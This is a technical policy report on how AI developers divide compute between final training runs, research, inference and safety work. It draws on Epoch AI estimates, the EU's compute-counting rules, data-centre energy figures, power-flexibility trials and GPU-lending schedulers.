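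Most of OpenAI's $480 million was for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, that the model's final run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives roughly 185 million accelerator-hours, 66 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, at a cost of about $390 million. Epoch AI had less evidence for the other models. For Sora Turbo, a video generator, its high estimate of training FLOP is 100 times its low estimate.

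The $5 billion figure is also uncertain. It comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, when spending for the last quarter was still a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years and doubled the $1 billion. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, research compute would total $6 billion and the share for final runs would fall to 8%.

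By contrast, a mismatch in prices could make the final runs' share look too low. Epoch AI priced those runs at market rates of around $2 an hour, while OpenAI's 2024 spending implies about $3.60 an hour if the power-based estimate of its fleet is right. Pricing the final runs at $3.60 as well would raise their share to about 16%. However, the power-based estimate may be too low, which would make the $3.60 figure too high.

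### Spending, hours and FLOP give different shares

Denain and Wu warned that their percentages measure spending, not FLOP. Companies tune a final run to keep its chips busy, while experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs, so a dollar spent on experiments tends to buy fewer FLOP. If OpenAI's final runs had a utilisation of 30% and its other research 15%, the 9.6% of spending that went to final runs would have bought 17.5% of the FLOP. Under the same assumption, MiniMax's 22.6% would have bought 37%, so final runs would still account for less than half of the FLOP at both companies.

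Spending is the more useful of the two measures for estimating what a company could redirect, because a chip left idle by a failed experiment is as unavailable for other work as one that is fully used. But spending is an imperfect proxy for accelerator-hours when a company pays different prices for different chips.

Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier put more of their compute into final runs. Such companies can copy ideas that others have tested, or train on the outputs of stronger models, and so need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, as does Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, since it is close to OpenAI's. With only three companies and such wide ranges, the differences between them are weak evidence. The finding that final runs took well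 under half is much better supported, since even MiniMax's share would have to more than double to reach half.

The share can also change quickly within one company. Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that OpenAI used a smaller final run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, while its research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. The size of OpenAI's largest final run would therefore have wrongly suggested that its research was shrinking.

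### Research and inference

OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, of which $1.8 billion went to inference and the remaining $5 billion (74%) to research. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, the company split its compute roughly evenly between the two. This is consistent with the projected $9 billion for research, which would be 55% of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on compute that year. Research spending therefore grew by about 80%, but its share of the total fell because inference spending rose about fourfold.

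Epoch AI has comparable figures for three other developers:

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | not separately reported | not separately reported | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
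| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Anthropic row is the least certain. It relies on a press report of the company's "optimistic" projections near the end of the year. The $2.7 billion is the cost of sales implied by a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue, and using it here assumes that the whole cost of sales was compute. OpenAI's $1.8 billion presumably excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, so the research share of all compute used for OpenAI's models in 2024 was below 74%.

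OpenAI's final training runs took 9.6% of its spending on research compute in 2024, and 7% of its spending on all compute. If they had taken the same share of research compute in 2025, they would have taken about 5% of all compute spending that year. Nobody has published the 2025 share of research compute, but it may have fallen, since GPT-5 had a smaller final run.

### How the European Union counts training compute

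The EU's AI Act requires developers to estimate the compute that goes into individual models. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate this compute. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

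As a general rule, developers must count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The Commission applies the rule as follows:

| Compute spent on | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Any calculation that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
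| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed experiments in generating data | No |
| Training a larger model whose outputs then teach this one | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | No |

Whether an experiment's compute counts depends on whether its output goes into the model or only teaches people something. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed the full set to find those 10. But it doesn't count a month of compute used to discover a more efficient training method, because that work improved the model only through what people learnt.

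Developers can estimate the total from their hardware use or from the model's architecture. They are allowed an error of up to 30%, and they must count every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. The Commission offers the six-FLOP rule only for certain dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The restriction matters for a model like V3, because the rule gives about a third of the 10²⁵ threshold if applied to its 37 billion active parameters and six times the threshold if applied to all 671 billion.

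DeepSeek's published cost for R1 covers only a small part of the training that the Commission's rule would count. The rule would include V3's training, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's parameters. If an hour of computing is priced the same for both models, the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1 is about 5% of their combined training cost.

A developer must estimate the compute for a large pre-training run before the run starts, since it allocates that compute in advance. If it expects to cross the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and describing its method. A developer can therefore be expected to know roughly how much compute a large run will need before starting it.

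The notifications would still not show what share of a company's compute goes to safety. They cover individual models and leave out customer inference and most experiments, which together make up most of a company's compute. Adding up the figures for all of a company's models would not fill that gap, and it could count some training several times, because the total for a model built from another's parameters includes the other model's FLOP. Each total also accumulates over the model's whole life, so it doesn't match a company's spending in any particular year.

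The rules also don't separate safety work from other work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests updates its parameters, so that compute is in the total. Doubling this training would raise the reported number, but the increase couldn't be distinguished from additional capability training. Testing whether the training worked counts as a diagnostic, which the developer can leave out, so a company could double its red-teaming and report the same number.

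The Commission chose a training compute threshold to classify models, though it calls training compute an imperfect proxy for their capabilities. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Raising the threshold would change which models fall under the rules, but the missing compute would still not be counted.

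### What stopping one large run would free

A large training run takes up a big part of a developer's fleet for a few months, and then the chips go to other work. GPT-4.5's final run probably lasted from May to September 2024. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily that year from about 100,000 to nearly 400,000 H100e, it had about 200,000 in the middle of the run. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, which would be between a fifth and a half of the fleet at that time. Yet all of OpenAI's final runs together took only about a tenth of the year's research spending.

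On the middle estimates, OpenAI would have freed about 63,000 chips at once if it had stopped the run halfway. These chips were all on one fast network, so they would have suited almost any other large job. But the run would have ended about two months later anyway, so stopping it would have gained about 92 million accelerator-hours, or 5% of what OpenAI's fleet provided in 2024.

The company's other work would have continued during the run. If inference took the same share of the fleet as it did of annual spending, it used around 53,000 H100e, which leaves about 84,000 for experiments, data generation and smaller training runs. On these figures, the final run used less than half of the research compute. At the high estimate of 100,000 chips for GPT-4.5, it would have used about two-thirds, so the split during the run is much less certain than the split over the year.

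A company that stopped the final run could also keep running the experiments it uses to learn how to train its next model. If its researchers have more experiments waiting, they can run them on the freed chips, and capabilities compute need not fall. The company can later resume the final run from the last saved copy or start again with a better method. The effect of any pause, including those OpenAI announced in 2026, therefore depends on which other jobs it covers and who gets the chips.

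If OpenAI had given all the remaining hours of GPT-4.5's run to safety research, safety's share of its research spending would have risen by about 4 percentage points for 2024. To keep the share at that level in 2025, OpenAI would have had to take chips from other work.

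## What energy figures count, and how quickly power use can change

Companies rarely publish their research spending or chip counts, but utilities meter the electricity they supply to every large data centre. This makes energy use an appealing total against which to measure safety's share. A Google study of its Gemini assistant shows how much an energy figure depends on which machines it covers, and a trial in Phoenix, Arizona, shows how quickly software can lower a cluster's power use.

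### The energy of one Gemini prompt

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, reported that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. They also gave a narrower count, closer to the method of earlier studies:

| Equipment | Narrow count | Full count |
|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.10 Wh | 0.14 Wh |
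| Host processors and memory | not counted | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines kept ready for users | not counted | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and electrical losses | not counted | 0.02 Wh |
| Total | 0.10 Wh | 0.24 Wh |

The full count is 2.4 times the narrow one, partly because it includes more equipment and partly because the narrow count used data from only the most efficient 10% of data centres, to imitate a benchmark run on busy chips. Across the whole fleet, active accelerators alone used 0.14 Wh per prompt, and including the other equipment multiplies that by about 1.7.

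Google measured power at each machine's power supply and recorded how long the machine was assigned to Gemini. It multiplied power by time, then by the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the facility's total energy divided by the energy of its computing equipment. It then divided the result by the number of prompts to get the energy per prompt. This figure includes energy used by supporting models that classify and rank, but not energy used for training or data storage.

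Differences in PUE alone can change an energy share. Google's average is 1.09, while *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026) cites an industry average of 1.54. The same job would therefore use about 41% more electricity in an average data centre than in one of Google's.

The measured energy use of a single server also depends on which parts are counted. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (2026) split the energy used by a server with eight H100s among its GPUs, its main processors and everything else. Fans, memory, internal switches and other parts used 34 to 40% of the total, so the GPUs' own power sensors alone would miss more than a third of it.

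Google's "median" is also unusual. The company ranks its models by their average energy per prompt, finds the model that answers the middle prompt, and reports that model's average. It chose this method because a few very demanding prompts would raise an ordinary average. Those prompts still count toward total energy use, so multiplying the reported 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts doesn't give Gemini's electricity use.

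A typical energy figure can be far too low for long answers. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimated a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large models at Microsoft's scale, and 3.91 Wh for queries 15 times as long. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) modelled a whole institution's use, with Australian universities as the example. In this model, the most demanding 10% of requests used about 60% of the electricity, and one visible prompt could trigger several more model calls, as happens with AI agents. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of visible prompts missed about 70% of the electricity modelled for present use, and 93% in a heavy-use scenario for 2030.

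These percentages come from a simulation with assumed mixes of tasks, not from measurements of any provider. Even so, an analyst who estimated a company's inference energy this way would understate the denominator and therefore overstate the safety share.

No newer public figure has replaced Google's 2025 figure. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* still relied on it and noted that no independent party had verified it.

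### The same safety work as a share of energy and of compute

Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a workload on older chips uses a larger share of a company's energy than of its computing power.

Suppose a company runs safety research on 10,000 A100s and everything else on 50,000 H100s. The A100 is rated at 400 watts and has 0.315 times the H100's peak speed, and the H100 is rated at 700 watts. If every chip ran at its rated power all year, the shares would be:

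| Measure | Safety research | Everything else | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours | 87.6 million | 438 million | 16.7% |
| Energy used by the chips | 35 GWh | 307 GWh | 10.3% |
| H100e-hours | 27.6 million | 438 million | 5.9% |

If the company moved its safety work to H100s at the same utilisation, it would need 3,150 of them to do the same work. They would draw 2.2 MW instead of 4 MW, and safety's share of energy would fall from 10.3% to 5.9%. The company could also raise that share by giving its safety researchers the oldest chips.

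The H100 is now an older chip and needs about 1.8 times as much IT power per H100e as a GB200. If a safety team's H100s supplied 10% of a company's H100e-hours and GB200s supplied the rest, the team would account for about 16% of the company's IT energy.

Google's computing, like OpenAI's, has grown faster than its electricity use. The company reported that its data centres delivered over six times as much computing per unit of electricity as five years earlier. According to Brandt, Google's electricity demand rose by 37% in 2025. If efficiency improved in 2025 at its five-year average rate, Google's computing roughly doubled that year.

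A safety team waiting for data or code could hold many accelerator-hours while using little electricity, because idle chips draw less power. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured 756 GPUs at a university every second for 31 days. One Nvidia L40S drew about 110 watts while a program was loaded but doing almost nothing, and about 35 watts after the program ended. In long jobs, GPUs had no program loaded for 24% of their assigned time, but that time accounted for only 7% of the energy.

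Energy use also depends on how a company spreads work across its chips. When Lei and colleagues replayed a record of coding requests on eight GPUs, concentrating the work on fewer of them cut GPU energy to 56% of its original level, with almost the same overall utilisation. The slowest responses took much longer. A company that made this change to the way it serves customers would raise safety's share of energy without giving safety research any more chips.

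Contracted power is a maximum, and a site's average draw can be far below it. The university's GPUs drew an average of about 132 watts each, or 41.6% of their rated power. A busy commercial training cluster would probably come much closer to its limit.

### What outsiders can learn from a meter

Energy figures are more useful for checking a claim about a site than for measuring the share of compute that goes to safety. For example, 20,000 H100s at full load would need about 41 MW, including cooling, in a building that draws 1.4 times the power of its IT equipment. If a company claimed to have that many chips busy at a site where the meter stayed at 10 MW, the claim would almost certainly be false. A reading of 41 MW would be consistent with the claim, but it wouldn't show whether the jobs were safety research, since training a more capable model can draw the same power.

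A site's electricity supply also limits what it can run. But the limit is on watts, so replacing a site's H100s with GB200s would raise its computing capacity by about three-quarters without a larger supply.

The grid meter can also miss part of the supply. Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield describe a trend towards data centres generating some or all of their own power. An inspector would need to meter those generators too.

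### The Phoenix trial

In May 2025, Emerald AI tested its power-management software on 256 A100 GPUs in a commercial Oracle data centre in Phoenix. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software cut the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours during peak electricity demand on two days. The local utilities had asked for the cluster to ramp down over 15 minutes and back up over another 15, without surging above its earlier level afterwards.

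The software decided which jobs to slow by using labels that set how much throughput (work completed per second) each could lose over three to six hours:

| Label | Permitted loss of throughput | Jobs in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None | Live inference |
| Flex 1 | Up to 10% | Some inference |
| Flex 2 | Up to 25% | Fine-tuning, some inference |
| Flex 3 | Up to 50% | Training, fine-tuning, some inference |

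To reduce power, the software could cap the power of each GPU, pause a job after saving its state, or let a job continue on fewer GPUs. On 1 May it paused jobs and ran jobs on fewer GPUs, and on 3 May it used power caps and pauses.

Capping a GPU's power slows its job but keeps the GPU assigned to it, so capping frees power but no accelerator-hours. Pausing a job frees both power and chips, and another job could use those chips if the power limit allowed it.

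All 212 jobs in the 33 experiments stayed within their permitted loss of throughput. Live inference ran untouched, but a training job could lose half its throughput and still stay within its limit. Lowering the power cap slightly below 400 watts reduced throughput only a little, while lowering it further had a larger effect. In the middle of the range, pre-training was more sensitive to the cap than fine-tuning or inference.

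A company's mix of jobs limits how closely it could repeat this result. In one mix, live inference occupied 14 of the 32 servers. If all the servers drew equal power, cutting the total by 25% would require a 44% cut on the other 18. A company that used most of its chips for live customer requests might have too little flexible work to cut power by 25% at one site.

The 25% figure also covers only GPU power. The 256 A100s are rated to draw at most 102 kW in total, so the cut was no more than about 26 kW. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) attributes 50 to 70% of a data centre's power use to accelerators. If the other equipment drew the same amount as before, a 25% cut in GPU power would reduce the whole site's power use by 12.5 to 17.5%.

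The researchers, most of whom worked for Emerald AI, chose and profiled the jobs before the power cuts. The trial is good evidence that software can reduce GPU power predictably on a prepared cluster, but weaker evidence that it can do so across a developer's whole fleet.

### Faster cuts in London

Emerald AI ran a harder test in December 2025 at a London data centre operated by Nebius, a cloud company. The cluster had 96 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs and drew 130 kW. This time the software had no advance data on when jobs would start or finish, and Nebius provided readings from rack power meters to check the GPU sensors.

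*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cluster cut its power use by about 30% within 40 seconds of an unannounced request. A 40% cut took about a minute. In other tests, the cluster held reductions of 10 to 40% for two to ten hours. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by the US electricity research institute EPRI and its partners in the trial, puts the performance of the highest-priority jobs at 98.8% during a long reduction. Lower-priority jobs accounted for most of the lost performance.

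The London cluster ran training, fine-tuning and batch inference (requests that can wait), so its results don't show what would have happened to live service for customers. Emerald AI tested that with two Oracle clusters, in Virginia and Chicago, each with 80 H100s running the same language model. Benchmark software sent them a steady stream of requests. When operators limited the Virginia GPUs to 375 watts each, a load balancer sent some of the requests to Chicago. Virginia's users would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first word of an answer. Delays in Chicago rose sharply but briefly, until more GPUs there came into service.

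All these clusters were tiny compared with a frontier developer's sites. The World Economic Forum (2026) described plans for a 96 MW data centre in Virginia, over 700 times the size of the London cluster, that would adjust its power in the same way. According to *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* (2026), Google reported in March 2026 that it had contracts with US utilities covering 1 GW of cuts in power use. The contracts show that Google expects to be able to make these cuts, but not how much of the reduction would come from AI research.

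### Giving the power to other chips

A data center can cut its power use within a minute, but the same amount of computing becomes available elsewhere that quickly only if spare GPUs are ready to run it. The London cluster's 30% cut freed about 39 kW, enough for about 29 more GPUs of the same kind. To use that power, Nebius would have needed those GPUs already installed in the building, with cooling, network connections and a job to run. The shift from Virginia worked because Chicago already had spare GPUs and the same model.

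If a site doesn't have the chips, installing them can take months, as it did at CoreWeave. A new site also needs a grid connection, and Morstyn and colleagues say the wait is more than five years in some cases in the US and Europe. Cutting power use at an old site doesn't automatically give a new one the right to draw that power, because the two sites may depend on different power lines and substations.

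Connections take so long partly because grid planners in Great Britain must assume that a large data centre will draw its maximum power at the worst possible time. The queue for large new connections there grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to EPRI. A firm connection lets the customer draw its full capacity even when the grid is under stress. A non-firm connection can start sooner because it needs fewer grid upgrades, but the operator may cut the customer's supply, sometimes completely and usually without compensation.

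Software like Emerald AI's could make non-firm connections more acceptable to AI companies. Colangelo and colleagues cite estimates that the US grid could take up to 100 GW of new data centres if those data centres cut their power by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year. This would lower the annual energy use of a site otherwise running at full power by only about 0.6%.

The extra connections would increase total compute, and companies would decide separately how much of it to give to safety. During a power cut, the jobs they had labelled as flexible would lose throughput. If a company protected customer service and its main training run but labelled safety experiments Flex 3, those experiments could lose up to half their throughput while the company kept all its promises to the grid.

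## How clusters lend inference machines to training and take them back

Many of the inference machines that AI companies keep for their busiest hours are mostly idle at other times. Scheduling software can lend them to training jobs until customer demand rises again. Engineers have published several accounts of this practice since 2022. In the best cases, machines switched between inference and training within seconds, but only some kinds of work could run on machines lent this way.

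### The steps of a loan

A scheduler is a program that assigns jobs to machines. When customers send fewer requests, the inference scheduler calculates how many machines it still needs, including a margin for sudden rises, and releases the others. It stops sending new requests to the released machines and clears the model from their GPU memory.

The training scheduler can use the released machines to start a waiting job or resume one from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the job's state, including its position in the training data). It can also add them to a running job if that job is elastic, meaning it can run on a changing number of machines. The software copies the model to the added machines and divides the training examples among more GPUs.

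When demand returns, the inference scheduler requests machines, and the training scheduler chooses which ones to hand over. Taking machines from a running job is called "preemption". An elastic job can finish its current step and continue on fewer machines, but any other job has to stop and go back in the queue. It later restarts from its last checkpoint, losing the work done since, or from the beginning if it has no checkpoint. Once the machines are free, the inference software loads its model onto them and they start answering requests.

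A sudden preemption wastes more compute on a large job than on a small one. If a job saves a checkpoint every hour, an unannounced stop loses half an hour of work on average. That is 4 accelerator-hours on one eight-GPU server, but 1,024 on a cluster the size of the one DeepSeek used to train V3. Giving the job time to save first avoids most of this loss, but customers have to wait for the machines while it saves.

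### Aryl: small inference chips for training jobs

*Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheduler for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ByteDance ran separate clusters of 3,544 GPUs for training and 4,160 for inference. On average, about 65% of the inference GPUs were in use, rising to nearly 95% at the busiest hours. Meanwhile, training jobs waited more than 50 minutes on average to start.

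Most of the training GPUs were Nvidia V100s, which had 32 GB of memory in the researchers' tests, while most of the inference GPUs were T4s with 16 GB, so a job that filled a V100 would not fit on a T4. Where necessary, Aryl reduced memory use by halving the batch size, the number of training examples a GPU processes at once, because each example's intermediate results take up memory. Smaller batches don't shrink the model, so one whose parameters needed more than 16 GB would still have been too big. Aryl lent T4s only to jobs whose owners hadn't asked for a particular type of GPU, and these made up at most 21% of the total.

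The T4s were also much slower, and Li, Xu and colleagues counted each one as a quarter of a V100. If the inference cluster were all T4s and 35% of them were free, it could lend about 1,460 GPUs, but these would do the work of only 364 V100s, or about 10% of the training cluster. The usable amount was lower still, because the inference cluster had to keep some GPUs in reserve.

Aryl lent whole servers and tried to recall the ones that would stop the fewest jobs. For example, recalling two servers that ran the same job stopped one job, while recalling one server from each of two jobs stopped both. Aryl also put the optional parts of elastic jobs on separate servers and recalled those first. On average, this met about half of each recall without stopping any job.

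The researchers tested Aryl mainly in a simulator, replaying 15 days of ByteDance's job records that covered 50,390 training jobs. The average wait fell from 51 to 33 minutes, and the average time from submission to completion from 4.6 to 3.1 hours. The share of GPUs in use across both clusters rose from 52% to 66%. Elastic jobs account for part of this improvement. Lending alone cut waits by a factor of 1.39 and completion times by 1.34, compared with 1.53 and 1.50 for the full system.

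The simulation probably overstates these gains somewhat. It added 63 seconds to every preempted job, the average time it took to stop a job, move it to other servers and reload its checkpoint in a test on 64 real GPUs. But Li, Xu and colleagues wrote that many jobs at ByteDance didn't save checkpoints, and those jobs would have lost all their progress when preempted. On the 64 GPUs, the full system cut waits by a factor of 1.38 and completion times by a factor of 1.22.

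### EasyScale: 362 preemptions in a day

Changing the number of GPUs during a training job can also change the model it produces. *EasyScale* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) tested two earlier elastic systems by training an image classifier on varying numbers of GPUs. With one of these systems, overall accuracy varied by up to 2.8%, and accuracy on individual types of image by up to 17.3%. A researcher using borrowed machines could therefore mistake an effect of the changing GPU count for a result of the experiment.

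EasyScale prevents this by fixing the number of workers at the start. A worker is the part of the program that processes one portion of each batch. If the job has eight workers and only two GPUs, the workers take turns on them. Training takes longer, but the final model is identical to the one eight GPUs would have produced. When the number of GPUs changes, EasyScale saves a checkpoint and restarts with the workers redistributed across the GPUs.

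The researchers' company, which they did not name, used EasyScale on a cluster of more than 3,000 GPUs previously reserved for inference and software development. During one day in late 2021, training jobs used an average of 459 idle GPUs. The jobs released GPUs within seconds when inference needed them and took up idle ones again within five minutes. Training jobs were preempted 362 times that day, about once every four minutes, and none failed.

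An average of 459 GPUs comes to about 11,000 accelerator-hours a day, or at most 15% of what the cluster could provide. The GPUs' processing units were also busy 62.1% more of the time than on a day before the change, though comparing two single days is weak evidence for the usual gain. The jobs that borrowed machines survived 362 preemptions, which is good evidence that a company can lend machines at short notice without breaking those jobs.

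The result applies only to jobs in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model, as EasyScale required. Li, Xiao and colleagues left larger models for future work. Frontier language models don't fit on one GPU, so developers split them across many, and losing a single GPU removes part of the model. Even among ordinary jobs at the same company, those that used more than eight GPUs accounted for 61.7% of the failures caused by recalled machines, compared with 5.3% for jobs that used one GPU.

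### DeepSeek's day and night

DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models on H800s, the same type of GPU it had trained them on, so it avoided Aryl's memory problem. During the day, it used all its nodes (servers with eight H800s each) for inference, and at night it moved some of them to research and training. The Chinese technology site 智东西 (2025) reported on 1 March that DeepSeek had published a description of its inference system, and DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduces the main points.

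In the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time, the two models used 278 nodes at the peak and 226.75 on average. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives the same figures, and they also agree with the daily cost that DeepSeek published, $87,072 at $2 per GPU-hour:

- 226.75 nodes × 8 GPUs × 24 hours = 43,536 accelerator-hours used for inference
- 43,536 accelerator-hours × $2 = $87,072
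- (278 − 226.75) nodes × 8 GPUs × 24 hours = 9,840 accelerator-hours freed

The freed hours are equivalent to 410 GPUs running all day, or 18% of the 2,224 GPUs in use at the peak. This is an upper limit for those nodes on that day, reached only if each one started other work as soon as it stopped serving customers.

The 9,840 accelerator-hours freed each day are a lot for small jobs. The 80-hour run that DeepSeek reported for R1 took about 41,000, so four nights of freed hours would roughly cover it. But if DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to 50,000 GPUs, as SemiAnalysis estimated, the freed hours were less than 1% of their total daily capacity.

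Lending on a daily cycle also makes a snapshot of safety compute unreliable. Suppose the freed hours came from 820 GPUs for 12 hours each night, and DeepSeek gave all of them to safety research. Safety research would have 37% of the 2,224 GPUs at midnight and none at noon, or 18% of the day's accelerator-hours. A company that published only the midnight figure would be reporting accurately but would appear to give safety research twice its actual daily share.

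### How recovery time limits what a company can lend

A loan that lasts all night leaves shorter quiet periods unused. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLess*, looked at whether Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, could use those as well. They studied a week of requests to 223 mostly little-used models, which ran on 1,100 Nvidia H20 GPUs. In their analysis, a model that had received no requests for a set time gave up its GPUs until the next request arrived:

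| Time without requests before lending | GPU time freed | Recalls per GPU per day | Freed time in periods of an hour or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 52.6% | 194 | 54% |
| 1 minute | 47.8% | 99 | 59% |
| 5 minutes | 37.1% | 16 | 74% |
| 30 minutes | 26.7% | 2.8 | 90% |

Waiting longer before each loan greatly reduces the number of recalls but frees less time. With the one-minute rule, half of the loans lasted about a minute or less, though most of the freed time came from loans longer than an hour.

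The table doesn't account for whether customers would accept the delay when a model's GPUs had to be returned. Loading a large model from disk took more than four minutes. ModelLess instead keeps a copy of the model in the server's main memory, so it can clear a GPU in about one second and reload the model in about four seconds. With a recovery time of five seconds and the best waiting rule for each model, Ant Group could have lent 46% of its GPU time without exceeding the researchers' limits on customer delays, compared with less than 8% if recovery took four minutes.

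The chips and customer demand were the same in both calculations, so almost all of the difference came from preparation. The operator has to give each server enough main memory for the models it might run and start every model once in advance. In the test, copies of two models and their working data took up about 1.5 TB. An outside analyst who knew only how many GPUs were idle could therefore be wrong by a factor of six about how many the company could lend.

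Even the 46% is an upper limit, because Shi and colleagues assumed that borrowers always had work ready, ignored which GPUs were in the same server, and chose the waiting rules after seeing the week's requests. They tested actual lending on one eight-GPU server for four hours at a time, and the slowest 1% of customers waited at least 10 seconds for the first word of an answer.

Ant Group also had about 3,000 GPUs, nearly three times the number in the study, assigned to models that received no customer requests. It kept these models loaded in case it needed to return to an earlier version or run more tests, and automatic health checks prevented the software from treating them as idle. Lending these GPUs would mainly require changing the health checks, though the researchers didn't test how many they could recover.

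### Work that can use borrowed machines

The easiest jobs to move consist of many independent pieces. An evaluation may put thousands of separate questions to a model, so if the scheduler recalls a machine, the evaluation only has to rerun the questions in progress. The same is true when a model generates training data. Small experiments that fit on one server also work if they save checkpoints. These jobs can move only if the company's security rules allow research models on machines that serve customers.

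Even these jobs lose some output each time the cluster takes back its GPUs. ModelLess can save half-finished answers in main memory and continue them later. In the four-hour test, this produced 22% more output from the borrowed GPUs than discarding the answers and starting again.

Reinforcement learning is a more valuable use for borrowed machines. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that rollouts, the stage in which the model attempts tasks, took over 70% of the time spent training AI agents. Some training steps needed up to 5.7 times the planned number of attempts. A company that bought enough GPUs for the largest steps would leave many idle during the others.

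ROSE runs rollouts on GPUs that are serving customers. In earlier systems, a GPU switched completely between the customers' model and the model being trained, and switching back took tens of seconds. ROSE keeps both models in the GPU's memory and runs rollouts only when it can delay customers' requests without missing their time limit. If demand rises suddenly, it stops some rollouts and moves them elsewhere. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, 99% of customers received the first word within 0.84 seconds, under the one-second limit. With complete switching, the equivalent figure was 2.4 seconds.

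After every training step, the borrowed machines need the model's new parameters. These machines may be in a different data centre from the training cluster, connected by a relatively slow link. More than 95% of the parameters didn't change from one step to the next, so ROSE sends only the changes. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this took 21 seconds instead of 96.

Gao and colleagues reported that training with ROSE ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as on systems with a fixed number of GPUs. However, for the larger model, ROSE could borrow up to 64 GPUs on top of its own 48, so the comparison mainly measures the benefit of having more chips. They also replayed one day of customer requests on eight GPUs with a small model, and found that serving them kept only 18.9% of the GPUs' processing units busy on average. That figure may not be typical of a large company's fleet.

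A training system can't always treat rollouts as low-priority work, because the GPUs that update the model have to wait for them to finish. The GPUs that update the model also often far outnumber those producing rollouts. ModelLess therefore guarantees each reinforcement-learning job a minimum number of GPUs and recalls only the extra ones. *CTRL* (2026) instead runs rollouts and model updates on the same GPUs at once.

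Sharing a GPU in this way makes compute shares harder to measure, because each accelerator-hour on a ROSE machine is used partly for customers and partly for research. If a company counted all those hours as customer inference, any safety work on its other machines would look like a larger share of research than it was.

### Why a large run can use little of the spare capacity

The chips in a large training run exchange results at every step, so the whole run stops if one becomes unavailable, and it can't start until the scheduler has found all the chips it needs. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that V3 was trained on 2,048 GPUs. An average of 410 free GPUs is a fifth of that number, but might not have been enough to train V3 at a fifth of the speed.

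At best, 9,840 accelerator-hours a day would keep 2,048 GPUs busy for 4.8 hours. DeepSeek would have had to reduce inference to 22 nodes for those hours and use all 278 for the rest of the day. A run that took 57 days on dedicated machines would then have taken more than nine months, even if starting and stopping it each night took no time. If the number of free GPUs never reached 2,048, the run couldn't have used any of them.

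Ant Group's figures show the same problem over shorter periods. With the best waiting rules, the company could have lent 507 GPUs on average, but for about 5% of the time it would have had fewer than 342 to lend. A job that needed 342 GPUs would therefore have been short for about 72 minutes a day, and one that needed 507 would have been short more often.

Which GPUs are free also changes from minute to minute. Under the 30-minute rule, each GPU was recalled 2.8 times a day. A job that used GPUs from 100 different models would face about 280 recalls a day, or one every five minutes, if each model's recalls came at different times. If each recall stopped the job for 63 seconds, the average in Aryl's test, the job would lose nearly five hours a day. A very large model would probably take longer than 63 seconds to restart.

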